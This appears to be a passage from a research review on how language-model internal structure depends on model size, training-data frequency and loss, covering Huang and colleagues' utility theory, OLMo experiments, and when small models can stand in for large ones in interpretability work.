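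They report the same levelling off in Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, but these are weaker evidence than two independent families would be. The small Llama models are derived from the 8B model, and the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek models are retrained Qwen models.

A score can also level off because the measurement can't register further change. The models saw at most 20 words of preceding text, so a larger model couldn't benefit from a longer context. Most compression methods hardly changed the brain score, even though compression damaged the information about discourse, syntax and word forms that probes could find in the models. The score therefore misses some changes inside a model, and models above 3B may continue to differ in ways it doesn't detect.

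### When more frequent data can replace size

The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* presents more frequent training examples as a practical alternative to a larger model. The research behind it is by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, who began with a simple network that learns many tasks at once. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

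utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task.

In an invented example, a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature of strength 1. The utilities of the first five common features are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare feature's utility is 0.05. The rare feature ranks fifth, so a network of width 4 never learns it, however long it trains. If the rare task's share rises to 8%, its feature ranks fourth and the same network learns it instead of the common task's fourth feature. If the share falls to 0.25%, the network needs a width of 20 to learn the rare feature.

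Training on more text is therefore different from making a task more frequent in the text. Huang and colleagues distinguish between what a small model can learn from more text of the same mixture and what only a larger model can learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large model reaches a loss (average prediction error) of 2.5. If a small model would reach 2.4 with unlimited text, it can catch up by training longer. If it would never get below 2.6, more of the same text can't close the gap, but changing the mixture may help it learn a particular task it hasn't learned.

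They then trained OLMo models of 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on ordinary text, adding examples of two artificial tasks at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. All but the smallest model have 16 layers, so the models differ mainly in width. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer, and this also held when they were tested on examples they hadn't seen.

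Huang and colleagues also measured internal structure. For the comparison task, they looked for a direction in the activations that puts the tokens in their hidden order. Task features like this one were more complete in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. This is the best evidence in this section that size and data can affect the same structure, because the researchers controlled both. However, for this measure they varied frequency only at 1B and size at only one frequency per task, so the results don't show whether frequency affects the structure more in small models than in large ones.

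The proposed mechanism is interference, in which training on a rare example moves the weights towards solving it and ordinary text then pushes the same weights elsewhere. In the 20M model, the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that improves the comparison task (cosine similarity 0.10 ± 0.09). In the 1B model the overlap was 0.00 ± 0.02, so the model kept more of what it had learned until the next example. Models that received the same number of examples in widely spaced bursts ended up worse at the task. Two models trained on identical data could therefore differ if the data came in a different order.

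Huang and colleagues say only that raising a task's frequency "might" be more efficient than adding parameters, and they don't compare the resources each requires. They also didn't test larger models or models trained for unusually long. Applied to Karne's result, their account predicts that if Serbian Cyrillic is a rare form in Gemma's data, larger Gemma models should miss it less often, even if the order of the four conditions stays the same.

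### Is loss the variable that matters?

Larger models usually predict text better, so structure may depend on loss or general capability, and parameter count may matter only because it lowers loss. Loss also falls with more training tokens, so a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing the internal structure of such pairs.

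Suppose a small model finishes training with a loss of 2.8 and a structural measure of 0.40, while a large model from the same suite finishes with a loss of 2.4 and a measure of 0.70. The researcher then measures the large model at the checkpoint where its loss was also 2.8. If the measure there is about 0.40, loss is enough to explain the gap. If it is already near 0.70, something about size matters beyond its effect on loss.

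The researcher should test all the models on the same text and calculate loss per character if their tokenizers differ. A separate short run of the large model with a complete learning-rate schedule would be a fairer match than an early checkpoint from its full run. Comparing models of one size at several losses also helps. Models with equal average loss can still differ, because one may be better at common tasks and another at rare ones. If a structure is tied to a particular task, the researcher should also match loss on that task.

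Huang and colleagues' theory favours loss as the explanation. It suggests that a wide network learns features in order of utility, so partway through training it should have about the same features that a narrow network ends up with. Because Huang and colleagues measured task features at several checkpoints, they could check this in their OLMo models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* is also consistent with this view, although it studies outputs rather than internal structure. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14M to 12B parameters, it finds the same phases of training, in which predictions come to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences.

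Loss can't explain every structure, because the retraining experiments at 7B produced models with similar loss but very different activation outliers. Capability doesn't explain every structure either. Chen and colleagues found that OLMo 3 memorises a smaller share of its training text than the less capable OLMo 2 does at the same size, probably because OLMo 3's corpus is larger. None of the main comparisons in this section matches models of different sizes on loss, so for most of these structures we don't know whether loss is the explanation.

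### Wording that the evidence supports

| Study | Supported wording | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | In Gemma 3, miss rates follow the same order at 1B, 12B and 27B. | Labels are equally reliable at every size. |
| Memorisation heads | Pythia models of different sizes rely on similar layers to recite their training text, and other families rely on different ones. | The recipe determines how models memorise, whatever their size. |
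| Emotion geometry | Under one protocol, five families from 1.5B to 8B arrange emotions similarly. The closest pair shares weights by descent. | Families keep their emotion geometry as they grow. |
| Hyperbolicity | Between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the direction of the reported change depends on the text and the training. | Size hardly affects tree-likeness. |
| Brain encoding | On this measure, Qwen2.5 14B does no better than 3B. | Representations stop improving at 3B. |
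| Rare tasks | Larger models learn rarer tasks, and making a task more frequent lowers the size needed to learn it. | Enough data can replace size. |

### Using small models to study large ones

A researcher who can only study a 1B model needs to know which of these patterns applies. If the structure is the same at every tested size in a family, the 1B model is a reasonable stand-in for other sizes within that range, but less so for a model several times larger than the largest one tested. If families differ, the stand-in should come from the same family as the large model. If the direction of the effect of size depends on the input, no single small model is a safe stand-in, and the researcher has to measure at least one larger model on the same inputs. If the structure levels off at some size, a model just above that size is a better choice than the smallest one available.

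When a structure is tied to a rare task, the researcher can train a small model on data that contains the task more often. This shows that the small model can form the structure, but the structure may form under less interference than in a large model trained on ordinary data. The researcher should therefore check that both models solve the task in the same way before using one to explain the other.

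The same reasoning applies to claims that a structure emerges at a certain model size. If a structure appears at 1B parameters in one suite, that threshold is specific to the suite's data mixture. In the invented example above, cutting the rare task's share from 5% to 0.25% raised the required width from 5 to 20, even though the task did not change. Two laboratories training on different mixtures could therefore find different thresholds and both be right. Researchers who report a threshold should also estimate how often the relevant material appears in training, or say that this is unknown.

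Probes need the most care, because a probe may not transfer between models even when their geometry is similar. Two models can arrange 21 emotions in the same way while the direction for "afraid" differs between them, so a researcher has to refit the probe or learn a mapping between the models. The right layer can differ too. Emotion vectors were most distinct at a relative depth of about 0.54 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but 0.38 to 0.39 in the two Llamas. Even within one model, Karne's features show that a detector can work well in English and miss the same content in Serbian. A safety team that validates a deception probe on one model family should therefore test it again before relying on it in another family, using labelled examples in every language it will monitor.
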